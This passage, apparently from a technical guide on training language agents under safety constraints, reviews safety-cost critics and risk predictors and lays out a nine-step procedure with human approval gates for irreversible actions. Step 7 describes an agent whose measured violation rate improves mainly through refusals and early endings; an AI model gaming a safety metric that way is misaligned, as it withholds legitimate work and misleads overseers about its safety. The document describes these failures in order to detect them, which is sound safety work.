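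The method would work less well as episodes get longer, because the fit copies an unsafe episode's label to every frame in it. In a 50-turn episode with one harmful action, up to 49 turns would receive the wrong label. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that the critic needs enough experience near the safety boundary, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

*Risk-Gated Hierarchical Option Policies for Budgeted Web Navigation with Irreversible-Action Failure* (2026), another preprint without peer review, proposes a predictor that estimates how likely a web agent is to enter an irreversible failure within the next k steps. A higher-level policy chooses subgoals, such as searching or checking out, partly based on this risk. The short window makes the prediction easier to learn, but the predictor can't anticipate at turn 3 a failure at turn 48 unless k is at least 45.

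A safety-cost critic for a language agent seems plausible, but this is an inference from results on robots and on a small network with four rounds. Predicting cost once per turn instead of at every token would at least cut the number of predictions per episode from 20,000 to 50. A fair test would check whether the critic beats a simple table of average risk by task type and turn number on held-out episodes. It would compare their predictions several turns before a violation, because a critic that only recognises harm as it happens adds nothing to the cost signal.

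### A procedure for training an agent

The steps below start with the checks that take the least compute. The numbers are starting points for a violation limit of 2%, and no experiment has tested the sequence as a whole.

1. List the irreversible actions and block them outside the policy, for example by requiring a person's approval for payments. Train in a sandbox, and count every blocked attempt as a violation. This makes violations harmless and easy to measure. If a forbidden action gets past the block, stop training until someone has repaired it.

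2. Divide the tasks into groups before any episode runs, using the type of task and the starting model's typical number of turns. Set an absolute limit for each group. A percentage of an unsafe model's cost is not a limit that anyone can defend.

3. Run the starting model on about 1,000 episodes per group, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points at a rate of 2%. Have people check a sample of the episodes marked safe as well as those marked unsafe. If the cost signal misses serious harm, improve it before training.

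4. Train short runs with three or four fixed penalties, and include an agent that refuses every task in the comparison. If one penalty meets all the limits with an acceptable success rate, keep it and skip the multiplier. If even the largest penalty leaves long tasks unsafe, the agent probably doesn't know a safe way to complete them. It then needs demonstrations or easier tasks more than a higher λ.

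5. Otherwise, start each group's λ at the best fixed penalty for that group. Update it from a moving average of complete episodes, with a small step and a high cap. Over-sample the long tasks so that their rate is not mostly noise.

6. Add a cost critic only if it passes the held-out test. Without one, use the cost of whole episodes, and keep the groups of attempts large enough for some of them to differ in cost.

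7. At fixed intervals, compare the measured violation rate with human judgements of new episodes. Pause if the measured rate falls and the human one doesn't, if any λ stays at its cap, or if refusals and early endings account for most of the improvement in a group. Pause as well if success on the long tasks drops while their rate of safe success stays flat, the pattern that SafeVLA showed on SafeDojo's long tasks.

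8. Choose the final checkpoint on one set of tasks and test it on another. If ten checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 2% and each runs 128 episodes, there is a 54% chance that at least one shows no violations at all. Picking that one would look like progress.

9. Test each group separately with the multiplier frozen. Zero violations in 149 independent episodes support a rate below 2% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, the same confidence takes 2,995 episodes without a violation, and if nobody can afford them, the block from the first step has to remain in place after deployment.
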